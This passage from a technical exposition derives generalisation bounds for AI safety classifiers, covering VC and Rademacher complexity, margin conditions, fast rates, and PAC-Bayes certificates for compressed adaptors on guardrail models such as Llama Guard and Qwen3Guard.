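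A developer with 4,096 activations can also reduce V by replacing them with k random combinations, but the projection flips some decisions. Kabán and Durrant show that a Gaussian random projection flips the decision on an input with probability at most exp(−k cos²θ/2), where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. Near the boundary, cos θ is close to zero and flips are common. If some probe puts every training prompt on the correct side with a cosine of at least 0.5, their condition for a wider class of projections requires 266 combinations to keep the error from flips below 0.01 at 95% confidence. Using 266 combinations lowers √(V/n) from 0.64 to 0.16. With a cosine of only 0.1, the condition requires 6,636 combinations, more than the original 4,096 activations.

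### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension describes the worst set of inputs a family could meet. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs the developer actually has. Give each of the n prompts an independent random sign σᵢ, plus or minus with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a family is

E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the signs (a supremum replaces the maximum if no f attains it). A single fixed function scores zero, and a family of ±1 classifiers that can match every pattern of signs scores 1. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) motivate the definition with a thought experiment. Split the sample at random into two halves and subtract a classifier's errors on one half from its errors on the other. Each error then enters with a random sign, and the largest difference over the family indicates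 how badly a sample can mislead.

Their general bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the family satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, averaged over samples.

This supplies the constants missing from √(V/n). By Massart's lemma, if a family produces at most S patterns on the sample, the Rademacher complexity of its 0–1 losses is at most √(ln S/(2n)), which is 0.127 when ln S = 320. At 95% confidence, the true error rate of every 50-feature probe is at most 0.265 above its measured one, and the excess risk of ERM is at most 0.28. If the best probe has an error rate of 5%, the chosen probe's error rate is therefore guaranteed to be at most 33%. Reducing the excess-risk bound to the shortlist's 0.041 would take about 750,000 prompts. For probes on 4,096 activations, the bound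 is vacuous at the present sample size.

For linear scores f(x) = w·x, a limit on the size of the weights can replace the count of features. Let the weights have length at most B and the inputs length at most r. The best match to a given set of signs has w pointing along the vector Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is B/n times the average length of that vector. In its squared length the cross terms σᵢσⱼ average to zero, which leaves n terms of at most r² each. The complexity is therefore at most

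Br/√n,

whatever the number of features.

To get from scores to errors, Bandeira and colleagues use a ramp loss. It is 1 for a prompt on the wrong side of the boundary, falls steadily to 0 as the score moves a margin γ onto the right side, and stays at 0 beyond that. The ramp has slope 1/γ, and by Talagrand's contraction lemma it multiplies the complexity by at most that factor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

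error rate ≤ average ramp loss + 2Br/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose inputs and weights have length 1 and every training prompt is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 0.1. The ramp loss is then zero, and with 10,000 prompts the true error rate is at most 24%. With a margin of 0.5, the limit is 8%. Both limits include all constants and are the same for 50 features as for 4,096. The developer has to fix the margin γ in advance or accept a looser limit from a union bound over several values.

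The number of features can still affect the bound through r. If each activation has a typical size of 1, an input with 4,096 activations has length 64, compared with about 7 for an input with 50. The bound then improves on VC dimension only if the extra activations also widen the margin.

### From logistic loss to errors

All the excess-risk bounds above apply to the probe with the fewest errors on the sample. Finding that minimiser is computationally intractable for many families, so developers minimise a convex surrogate loss instead. For probes this is usually the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the contraction lemma applies and the surrogate risk is easy to bound, but the developer cares about errors rather than surrogate risk.

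*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) relates logistic loss to error rate by comparing how much a wrong decision increases each. For inputs that are harmful with probability η, the lowest average logistic loss any score can achieve is the entropy H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). A score on the wrong side of zero has an average loss of at least ln 2. The wrong decision therefore raises logistic loss by at least ln 2 − H(η) above its minimum, and raises the error rate by |2η − 1|. At η = 0.6, ln 2 − H(η) is 0.020 and |2η − 1| is 0.2.

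Write ψ(θ) for the surrogate cost ln 2 − H((1 + θ)/2) of a decision that costs θ in error rate. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the comparison from single inputs to the population:

ψ( R(f) − R* ) ≤ R_log(f) − R*_log,

where R* is the Bayes risk and R*_log the lowest logistic risk that any function can achieve. Since ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic risk, the form that Zhong (2025) gives in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. Halving the limit on errors means cutting the excess logistic risk to a quarter. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), ψ(θ) is simply θ and there is no square root. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no larger ψ works for every distribution.

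The square root makes the bound on the error rate much looser. With Br = 1 and 10,000 prompts, the excess logistic risk within the family is at most 0.047 at 95% confidence. If the family contained the best possible score function, the excess error rate would be at most 0.31, slightly worse than the VC bound for minimising errors directly.

That condition matters more than the constant. The theorem's excess risks are relative to the best function of any kind, not the best linear probe. If the best probe's logistic risk is 0.05 above the overall minimum, the bound allows an excess error rate of 0.32 no matter how many prompts the developer collects.

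The failure can be real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a probe has one feature and no constant, 90% of prompts are harmful with feature value 1, and 10% are harmless with value 20. A positive weight flags everything and is wrong 10% of the time. But the logistic loss on a misclassified input grows in proportion to its score, so the harmless prompts outweigh the harmful ones. The weight with the lowest logistic risk is about −0.06, which makes the probe wrong 90% of the time. Hinge loss also leads to a negative weight. Adding a constant would fix this example, but not the general problem.

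Zhong's bounds compare a classifier with the best in its own family, but they include a "minimizability gap", the difference between the family's lowest surrogate risk and the average of the lowest losses the family could achieve on each input separately. In the example the gap is 0.68, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous. In practice the developer cannot estimate the gap, because it depends on the unknown η(x).

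Ji and colleagues show that minimising logistic risk can still select a suboptimal classifier in much better-behaved populations. They construct a bounded population, with no concentration of inputs near the best boundary, where the linear classifier with the lowest logistic risk has an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π). Here OPT is the lowest error rate of any linear classifier without a constant term. The result holds for the whole population, so more data would not help. It concerns very accurate classifiers, since this bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. If the density of inputs also varies smoothly with direction, logistic regression achieves an error rate within a constant and a logarithmic factor of OPT. Without that smoothness, adding a second round of training with a form of hinge loss achieves the same.

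The bound on the gap between true and measured error holds for all probes in the family at once, so it applies whatever training loss the developer uses. At 95% confidence, the true error rate of a 50-feature probe trained on logistic loss is at most 0.265 above its error rate on the training prompts. The developer loses only the bound on how much worse the chosen probe is than the best one in the family. A practical alternative is to train a shortlist of probes with different losses and penalties on one part of the data, then choose among them using the rest. The shortlist bound applies whatever loss produced the candidates.

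## Sharper bounds from the classifiers near the best one

The bounds for linear probes cover every probe in the family, including those that are wrong on half of all prompts. With 10,000 examples, ERM will instead choose a probe whose error is close to the lowest. Comparing two good probes on the same prompts often takes far less data than estimating the error rate of either.

In the earlier example, two classifiers have true error rates of 5% and 5.2%. If they err independently, they disagree on about 970 of 10,000 prompts, and the worse one makes fewer mistakes in roughly one sample in four. If instead they disagree on only about 40 prompts, and the better one is right on 30 of those, their error rates differ by the same amount, but the worse one makes fewer mistakes in under one sample in a thousand. Prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison.

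A developer with a shortlist can use this directly. Suppose each of K candidates disagrees with the best one on at most a share v of prompts. Bernstein's inequality, applied to the differences in loss, and a union bound over the candidates limit the excess risk to

√( 2v ln(K/δ) / n ) + 2 ln(K/δ) / (3n).

For 100 candidates, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.013 if v is 10% and 0.006 if v is 2%, compared with 0.041 from Hoeffding's inequality. These figures include all constants. The developer doesn't know which candidate is best, but can use unlabelled prompts to estimate how often each pair disagrees.

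The argument for linear probes is longer because some probes in the family disagree with the best one almost everywhere, so no small v covers them all.

### From a basic inequality to a fixed point

Van der Laan sets out the argument in three steps. Write Δ(f) = R(f) − R(f°) for the excess risk of f over the best classifier in the family. Because ERM picks the lowest measured error, R̂(f̂) is at most R̂(f°), and so

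Δ(f̂) ≤ [R(f̂) − R(f°)] − [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f°)].

This is the basic inequality. Its right-hand side is the sampling error in a single difference, whereas the earlier proofs bounded the two classifiers' sampling errors separately and added the bounds.

The next step, uniform local concentration, bounds that sampling error for all classifiers at once, with a tighter limit for those close to f°. Let D(f) be the share of prompts on which f and f° disagree. Under 0–1 loss, their losses differ only on those prompts, and by exactly 1, so the variance of the difference is at most D(f). The local Rademacher average measures how well such differences can fit random signs when D(f) is at most v:

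Rad(v) = E[ max over f with D(f) ≤ v of (1/n) Σ σᵢ dᵢ(f) ],

where dᵢ(f) is the loss of f on prompt i minus the loss of f°. At v = 1 the average covers the whole family. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, point out that bounds based on this global average can't shrink faster than 1/√n, because they ignore the fact that ERM uses only a small part of the family.

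How fast Rad(v) falls as v shrinks depends on the family. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, works out the simplest case, where the functions lie in a space of k dimensions. Each difference is then a combination of k orthonormal functions, with squared coefficients that sum to at most v. The average of each orthonormal function against random signs is typically about 1/√n in size, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality Rad(v) is at most √(kv/n). The bound for families with VC dimension V is nearly the same, with V in place of k and an extra factor of √ln(1/v).

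The next step is to find the point where this curve meets the line Rad(v) = v. Bartlett and colleagues call a function φ sub-root if it is non-negative, never decreases, and φ(v)/√v never increases. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a function has exactly one positive fixed point v*, where φ(v*) = v*. For φ(v) = √(Vv/n), the fixed point is V/n. The local Rademacher average need not be sub-root, so the proofs add scaled-down copies of all the loss differences to the family, which enlarges it only moderately.

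With this fixed point, van der Laan's theorem limits the sampling error for every f simultaneously to a constant times

√( v* D(f) ) + v*,

plus similar terms for the confidence level, with ln(1/δ)/n in place of v*.

The last step turns this into a bound on Δ(f̂), and for that it needs a link between disagreement and excess risk. A Bernstein condition supplies the link: the variance of the loss difference must be at most a constant times the excess risk. Here it is enough that D(f) ≤ Δ(f)/h for some positive h. Leaving out the constant and the confidence terms, the chosen classifier satisfies

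Δ ≤ √( v* Δ/h ) + v*.

The excess risk Δ appears on both sides of the inequality, but only under a square root on the right, which limits how large it can be. Since √(v*Δ/h) is at most Δ/2 + v*/(2h), the inequality gives Δ ≤ v*/h + 2v*. With v* = V/n, the excess risk is of order V/(nh). Halving the bound now takes twice as many prompts, rather than four times as many.

### The margin condition

The Bernstein condition holds when no prompt is too ambiguous. The margin condition that Massart and Nédélec use requires

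|2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every input x,

so the probability of harm stays at least h/2 away from one half. With h = 0.8, every prompt is either at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be harmful. Suppose also that the Bayes classifier belongs to the family, which makes it the best classifier f°. A classifier that departs from it on input x raises the error rate on that input by |2η(x) − 1|, which is at least h. Hence Δ(f) ≥ h D(f), as the argument requires. A probe with an excess risk of one percentage point can disagree with the best probe on at most 1.25% of prompts.

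Koltchinskii describes an iterative way to reach the fixed point, in which each round tightens the bound by considering only the probes that the previous bound allows. With no information about the chosen probe, D is at most 1, and the bound for the running example is √(V/n) = 0.071, leaving out constants. A probe with an excess risk of at most 0.071 disagrees with the best one on at most 8.9% of prompts, and repeating the calculation for only the probes within that distance gives 0.021. Further rounds give 0.012, 0.0086 and 0.0074, and the sequence converges to V/(nh) = 0.0064. Each round uses up a little of the permitted failure probability.

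This calculation leaves out the logarithm that comes with a VC family. Massart and Nédélec prove that, when h is greater than √(V/n), the expected excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

(V/(nh)) × (1 + ln(nh²/V)).

For smaller h, the bound is again a constant times √(V/n). They also prove that no method can guarantee less than a constant times the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nh). These two are equal at h = √(V/n), which is 0.071 in the running example. The hard population of 51 kinds of prompt from the discussion of VC dimension has exactly this margin. A narrower margin does not improve the bound, because the sample is too small to reveal it.

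When the margin is wide, the hard populations are those with rare kinds of prompt. Suppose h is 0.8 and each of the 51 kinds makes up about 0.016% of traffic, so that the sample contains one or two examples of each, and all other prompts are easy. A majority vote within each kind picks the wrong label for about one kind in six. Together the 51 kinds account for only 0.8% of traffic, so the excess risk is about 0.001.

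Whether the logarithm is necessary depends on the family. It is unnecessary for a family that consists only of every possible labelling of V kinds of prompt. For half-spaces, the sets that linear probes flag, Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound that contains the logarithm, so no method can avoid it. Their lower bound also has a factor of 1 − h, which makes the bound uninformative at h = 1, and they do not know whether the factor can be removed.

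Here are the values for a 50-feature probe and 10,000 prompts, without constants:

| h | Probability of harm never between | V/(nh) | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% and 100% | 0.0051 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 10% and 90% | 0.0064 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 25% and 75% | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 40% and 60% | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Without localisation, the figure is 0.071 whatever the margin h. At h = 0.8, localisation with the logarithm included roughly halves it, but below about h = 0.25 the logarithm cancels the gain. Localisation helps more with larger samples. With 100,000 prompts and h = 0.8, the figure is 0.005, compared with 0.023 without localisation.

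For the shortlist of 100, if h is 0.8 and the best candidate is the Bayes classifier, we can replace v by Δ/h in the earlier inequality and solve for Δ. Including the constants, this gives an excess risk of at most 0.003 at 95% confidence.

### What h means for safety data

The margin measures how strongly the input determines the label. A request for step-by-step instructions to make a nerve agent has a probability of harm near 1 under most policies, and a request for a pancake recipe has one near 0. Dual-use requests lie in between. If 30% of the people who send a certain penetration-testing request mean harm, |2η − 1| is 0.4 for that request, so h can be at most 0.4 for the whole population. If any kind of request, however rare, is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, h is zero.

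Changing the developer's policy can change h even if the traffic stays the same. If the policy prohibits working exploit code whatever the sender's purpose, the text may be enough to determine the label, and η is then close to 0 or 1. The same text leaves the label uncertain if the policy depends on the sender's intentions.

Giving the classifier more context never raises the Bayes risk, but it can narrow the margin. Suppose half of the penetration-testing requests come from verified professionals, who never mean harm, and 60% of the other requests are harmful. If the classifier sees only the text, the Bayes risk on these requests is 30%. If it also sees the verification status, the Bayes risk falls to 20%. But the unverified requests now have |2η − 1| = 0.2, so the largest possible h falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

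Unequal weights change the probability of harm from which the developer should measure the margin. With the earlier weights of 99 for a missed harm and 1 for a false alarm, the hard prompts are those with about a 1% chance of harm. Under 0–1 loss, these prompts would be among the easy ones.

Disagreement between annotators is a poor estimate of h. Two careful annotators may disagree because the text leaves the sender's purpose unclear or because one of them misread the policy. Only the ambiguity in the text affects the margin of the correct labels, although random label errors also shrink the margin of the recorded labels.

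### Allowing a few ambiguous prompts

Since a single ambiguous kind of request can make h zero, a condition on every input is hard to defend for safety data. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a weaker one, which limits how common ambiguous inputs are. In the form that Massart and Nédélec use, it requires

Δ(f) ≥ (h D(f))^θ

for some θ of at least 1, where both quantities compare f with the Bayes classifier. The margin condition implies the case θ = 1. Larger values of θ allow classifiers with a small excess risk to disagree with the best one on more prompts.

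Suppose the probability of harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. A classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share p of prompts adds at least p²/2 to the error rate, and it adds exactly that much when those prompts are the most ambiguous ones. The condition therefore holds with θ = 2 and h = 0.71, even though some prompts have a probability of harm of exactly one half.

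The fixed-point argument works as before. Disagreement is now at most Δ^(1/θ)/h, and solving

Δ = √( V Δ^(1/θ) / (nh) )

gives Δ = (V/(nh))^(θ/(2θ−1)). For θ = 2 the excess risk falls as n^(−2/3), between the slow rate of n^(−1/2) and the fast rate of 1/n.

A faster rate does not guarantee a smaller bound at a given sample size. For the evenly spread population, the formula gives 0.037 in the running example, but the logarithm in Massart and Nédélec's theorem raises this to 0.11, above the 0.071 that holds without any condition. If constants are ignored, the faster rate gives the smaller bound only after about 2.3 million prompts.

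Richer families slow the rate further. Suppose the bracketing entropy grows no faster than ε^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, instead of logarithmically as for a parametric family. The local complexity is then of order √(v^(1−r)/n), and the same algebra gives Tsybakov's rate

n^( −θ/(2θ + r − 1) ).

The exponents below show how the two conditions combine. A value of 0.67 means that the excess risk falls as n^(−0.67), apart from logarithms.

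| Family | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| r close to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the last row suggests, clear labels do not improve the rate if the family is large enough. *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (Shen and Wang, 2006) gives the example of a linear classifier that selects from far more variables than there are training examples, with a cap on the sum of the absolute weights. A sparse probe on a language model's raw activations, trained on a few hundred prompts, would be such a case.

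### Estimating the complexity from the sample

The local Rademacher average depends on the unknown population and the unknown best classifier. Bartlett and colleagues replace both with quantities the developer can compute. They average over random signs with the actual sample held fixed, measure distances between functions on that sample, and centre the neighbourhood on the chosen function f̂ instead of f°. The fixed point of the resulting curve, multiplied by a constant, bounds the excess risk with high probability. To find the fixed point, the developer can start from a large value and repeatedly replace it with the curve's value at that point. These values fall quickly towards the fixed point.

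Their theorem applies to convex families of real-valued functions, such as linear scores with bounded weights. It also requires a loss for which the squared distance from the best function is at most a known constant B times the excess risk. Squared loss meets this condition with B = 1 if scores stay within 1 of the labels. The set of 0–1 classifiers is not convex, so the theorem doesn't cover direct minimisation of the error count.

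The constants make the result unusable at ordinary sample sizes. For squared loss at 95% confidence, the estimated fixed point is at least about 543/n, and the theorem multiplies it by 705. With 10,000 prompts, the bound is therefore at least 38, although the loss never exceeds 1. Getting the bound below 1 would take at least about 383,000 prompts, even if the family had no complexity. Bartlett and colleagues say there is no reason to think their constants are optimal, and that a different proof would have replaced the 705 with 7 for losses with a suitable shape.

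Koltchinskii instead derives a bound from the set of all classifiers with an excess risk of at most some δ. The bound depends on how far apart the members of this set are and on how much the sample can distort comparisons between them. If δ is not too small, then with high probability every classifier whose measured error is within δ of the lowest has a true excess risk of at most 2δ. The developer can therefore study the near-best classifiers through the ones that look near-best on the sample. The bound does not need a value of h, because it uses the spread of the set instead.

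The method does poorly when two quite different classifiers are equally good. The set then stays wide however small δ becomes, and the bound can't fall faster than 1/√n. This is partly a weakness of the method, since either classifier would be an equally good choice. Koltchinskii found sharper measures of complexity for this case, but in his *Rejoinder* (2006) to comments on the paper he says he was unable to design a version that can be computed from data.

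### Objections to the fast rates

The size of the constants was a main complaint in that discussion. Shen and Wang warned that an upper bound may lie far above the actual excess risk, so a developer who uses it to choose between families may choose badly. They added that the constants are hard to determine in theory or in practice. Gilles Blanchard and Pascal Massart raised the same difficulty and compared the approach with holding out data. Koltchinskii largely agreed, but he defended the bounds because they explain how performance depends on V, h or the structure of the family. Held-out data do not show this, though they may select a model just as well. He also expected sharper constants to be "only a matter of time".

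This complaint rules out using the bound to certify a safety classifier. Massart and Nédélec do not give the constant in front of the 0.037 in the running example, so that figure is not a guarantee. The theory can support comparisons, for example that doubling the number of features raises the bound about as much as halving the number of prompts.

The other practical difficulty is that nobody knows h. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, recover the known rates with an analysis that almost completely separates the difficulty of the problem from the complexity of the family. They note that ERM can attain these rates without using h or any other measure of how easy the problem is, while Bayesian and penalised methods need a setting that matches it. But a developer who wants to state a numerical bound must supply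 a value for h, and no sample can confirm a condition on every possible prompt. The weaker condition has the same problem, and the developer must also justify a value for θ.

The most serious objection is to the assumption that the family contains the Bayes classifier, since a linear probe on 50 features almost certainly falls short of the best possible rule. Massart and Nédélec allow for this by adding twice the family's shortfall to their bound on the risk above the Bayes classifier. If the best probe's risk is 0.03 above the Bayes risk and h = 0.8, the bound becomes 0.06 + 0.037 = 0.097, still without constants. Subtracting the probe's 0.03 shortfall leaves a bound of 0.067 on the excess risk within the family, hardly better than the 0.071 obtained without localisation. More data can reduce the 0.037 but not the remaining 0.03.

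The fast rate can fail in this situation if the best two candidates err on different prompts, even when the text settles every label and h = 1. For example, the classifiers that err independently at rates of 5% and 5.2% disagree on 9.7% of prompts, although their risks differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The Bernstein condition would need a constant of about 48, equivalent to h = 0.02, and the constant grows without limit as the two error rates approach each other.

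For squared loss over a convex family of scores, van der Laan shows that the Bernstein condition holds relative to the best function in the family, even if that function is not the best possible. Shen and Wang similarly argue that the relation between variance and excess risk is more fundamental than the margin condition. A probe trained with squared loss can therefore have a fast rate for that loss, but the developer still has to convert this result into error rates, which raises the same difficulties as for logistic loss.

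### Whether ERM is the best method

A low error rate for the best classifier in the family also makes learning easier, and this route needs neither a margin nor the Bayes classifier. Write τ for that lowest error rate. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, state the bound for ERM as a constant times

√( τ V ln(1/τ) / n ) + V ln(n/V) / n,

leaving out the confidence terms. The best that any method could hope for, in the worst case, is a constant times √(τV/n) + V/n. With τ = 5%, the two expressions are 0.055 and 0.021 in the running example, again without constants.

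In the classical theory, ERM is optimal up to a constant when no candidate is perfect, but that result is for the worst case over all values of τ. Hanneke and colleagues show that it fails when τ is treated as known to be small. Any method that must return a member of the family, as ERM does, then loses a factor of √ln(1/τ) in the first term for some population. The factor is 1.7 at a best error rate of 5% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Their proof uses a family in which every classifier must flag exactly V of about V/τ kinds of prompt, although the rule to be learned flags none. A method confined to the family therefore has to choose V kinds to get wrong, which a method that can return other classifiers avoids.

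They also give the first algorithm proved to beat ERM in this setting. It looks for two near-best classifiers that disagree on a noticeable share of prompts. Exactly one of them is wrong on each such prompt, so the prompts they agree on must contain fewer of the errors. The algorithm sets the disputed prompts aside, repeats the search on the rest, and then trains separate classifiers for the disputed and undisputed prompts. The drawback is a factor of ln⁵(n/V) in the second term, which makes that term about 21 in the running example.

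Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) removed the extra logarithms in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Their method predicts each label from all the others, using a rule built from the patterns the family can produce on the sample. It then combines predictions from successively larger parts of the data. The resulting bound on excess risk matches the lower bound at every value of τ, up to a constant, which settles how fast excess risk can fall in the worst case. The constant in their theorem is 200 million. With V = 51, a best error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound needs about 10^17 prompts to fall below 1.

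## Computing a usable bound for a fine-tuned language model

Many safety classifiers are fine-tuned language models, which have far more parameters than any probe. One version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. VC-dimension bounds are too loose to be useful at this scale. For networks of piecewise-linear units, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension V is at least a constant times WL ln(W/L), where W is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. Language models are not piecewise linear, but even if V only equalled the number of parameters, √(V/n) would be 163 with n = 300,000 examples.

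Developers usually train a small add-on called an adaptor and leave the base model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. Even an adaptor has too many parameters for a bound based on parameter count to be useful. The smallest LoRA adaptor for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard has about 700,000 trainable parameters, so √(V/n) would be about 1.5 if V equalled that count.

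### Charging for the description

The shortlist bound divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among K candidates, but the proof doesn't need equal shares. Suppose the developer gives each classifier h a share P(h) before seeing the data, and the shares add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality at level δP(h), with a union bound, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier satisfies

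R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The list of shares is called a prior, P. A classifier h with a large share P(h) gets a tight bound, however many others are on the list. PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct) theory extends this to classifiers drawn at random from a distribution Q, replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. The two quantities are equal when Q always picks the same classifier h.

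A useful prior for fine-tuning favours models that differ little from the base model. Fix the base model and a program that rebuilds the fine-tuned model from a string of bits, and let P(h) be 2 to the power of minus the string's length. If no valid string is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the shares add up to at most 1. To meet that condition, a description of b bits must also announce its own length. With the code that Lamb and colleagues use, the total is

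b + ⌊log₂ b⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ b⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each bit adds ln 2, or 0.693, to ln(1/P(h)), whose units are nats. An 80-bit adaptor takes 91 bits in all, or 63 nats. The 8 billion parameters of the base model cost nothing, because the developer fixed them before seeing the sample.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. The bounds are for next-token prediction and cover models with over 800 million parameters. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on the error rate, so they had to combine it with a second compression method. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same kind of prior to models trained further by reinforcement learning, where the update must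 again have very few parameters.

### The bound with its constants

Lamb and colleagues replace the square root with a tighter inequality, a strengthened form of a bound by Olivier Catoni that Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, derive. Write C for the cost of the description in nats. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

R(h) ≤ min over λ > 0 of [ 1 − exp( −(λR̂(h) + C + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) ).

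Catoni's version required the developer to choose λ before seeing the data. This one holds for every λ at once, at the price of the term 2 + √(2n), so the developer can simply use the λ that gives the lowest limit. If the classifier makes no training errors, the limit keeps falling as λ grows, and approaches

1 − exp( −(C + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n ).

For the 80-bit adaptor with 792 examples and 95% confidence, C is 63.1 and the logarithm is 6.7, so their sum divided by 792 is 0.088. With no training errors, the certified error rate is therefore 8.4%. The square-root bound would give 20%.

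An 800,000-bit adaptor has a complexity term of about 554,500 nats. With 300,567 examples and no training errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 84%, which is vacuous because tossing a coin guarantees 50% without any data. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% would take about 5.3 million examples, again with no training errors.

Training errors raise the bound by more than the training error rate, because the allowance for sampling error also grows. If the 80-bit adaptor is wrong on 15% of the 792 examples, the bound is 33.5%, and the allowance grows from 8 points to 18.

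The method also improves the bound for the linear probe in the running example. Suppose the developer rounds the probe's 51 weights to 4 bits each and stores one 16-bit scale, for a total of 220 bits. If the rounded probe is wrong on 5% of the 10,000 training prompts, its true error rate is at most about 10%, compared with 31.5% under the VC bound. Both figures include all constants and assume independent prompts and correct labels.

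### Shrinking the adaptor to 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues reach 80 bits by restricting what training can change. They start from TinyLoRA, an existing design that derives the shape of each correction from the base weights and from random matrices that a stored seed can regenerate, so training sets only a few numbers. The smallest version has one trainable number per layer. Each number takes 2 bits when rounded to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, so the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard take 64 bits in total.

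The scales then take up most of the bits. One 16-bit scale per layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. With 792 examples and no errors, the limit would be 41%. The team's own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all layers, which brings the total to 80 bits. The real descriptions are slightly longer because they also record the random seed, whether the file is compressed, and which settings the developer chose. Recording a choice among K settings takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. Before rounding, this equals ln K nats, the same amount that the union bound adds for a shortlist of K candidates.

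Coarser rounding shortens the description but can change the model's decisions. In LoRA-GT, rounding to 2 bits raised the average loss on the training data by 0.065, and rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.004. For the 80-bit adaptor, going from 2 to 4 bits per number adds about 46 nats to the description. That is 0.06 nats per example for a sample of 792, but 0.00015 for one of 300,567. Accordingly, 2 bits gave tighter certificates on average for the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits did for the two large ones.

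### Certificates for five guardrail models

The study covers five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four safety benchmarks with several kinds of adaptor. They then used the training examples to compute certificates at 95% confidence for 0–1 loss and for Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

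LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss, while ordinary LoRA was vacuous in every one. These are the ranges across the five models under 0–1 loss:

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-GT, certified error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
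| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

On BeaverTails the certificates are only 0.6 to 1.8 points above the test error, so a tighter bound could barely lower them. The rest of each certificate is the classifier's own error, which is partly due to compression, as LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. On Aegis the difference reaches 16 points for the smaller Llama Guard. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, since its figures are the lowest test errors among six settings, whereas the team chose the LoRA-GT settings by certificate.

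This loss doesn't show up in the certificate, which bounds the chosen classifier's risk, not its excess risk. A developer who sees a certified error of 22.6% learns that the classifier's error on the stated population is no higher than that, but can't tell that another adaptor trained on the same data would make a third fewer errors.

The Brier certificates need a different baseline, the risk of a model that always answers 50%, which is exactly 0.25 whatever the labels. All five Brier certificates on Egida lie between 0.307 and 0.337, so they don't show that the classifier beats this constant answer, although Lamb and colleagues count them as non-vacuous. On BeaverTails they lie between 0.129 and 0.160, below the baseline.

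Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the adaptation affects a certificate more than the size of the base model does. This conclusion is useful for getting a tight certificate, but it is weaker as an explanation of why models generalise. Description length is part of the formula, so shorter descriptions would tighten the certificates even if length had no effect on true error.

### Compared with held-out data

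A developer could instead keep some examples out of training and use the exact binomial limit for held-out errors. Lamb and colleagues compare their certificates with a slightly looser held-out limit that has the same form as their own bound. At 95% confidence, its key term is ln 20, or about 3.0, divided by the number of held-out examples. The same term for the 80-bit adaptor is 69.8 divided by 792. At the same measured error, 34 held-out examples therefore give as tight a limit as all 792 examples give for the compressed adaptor.

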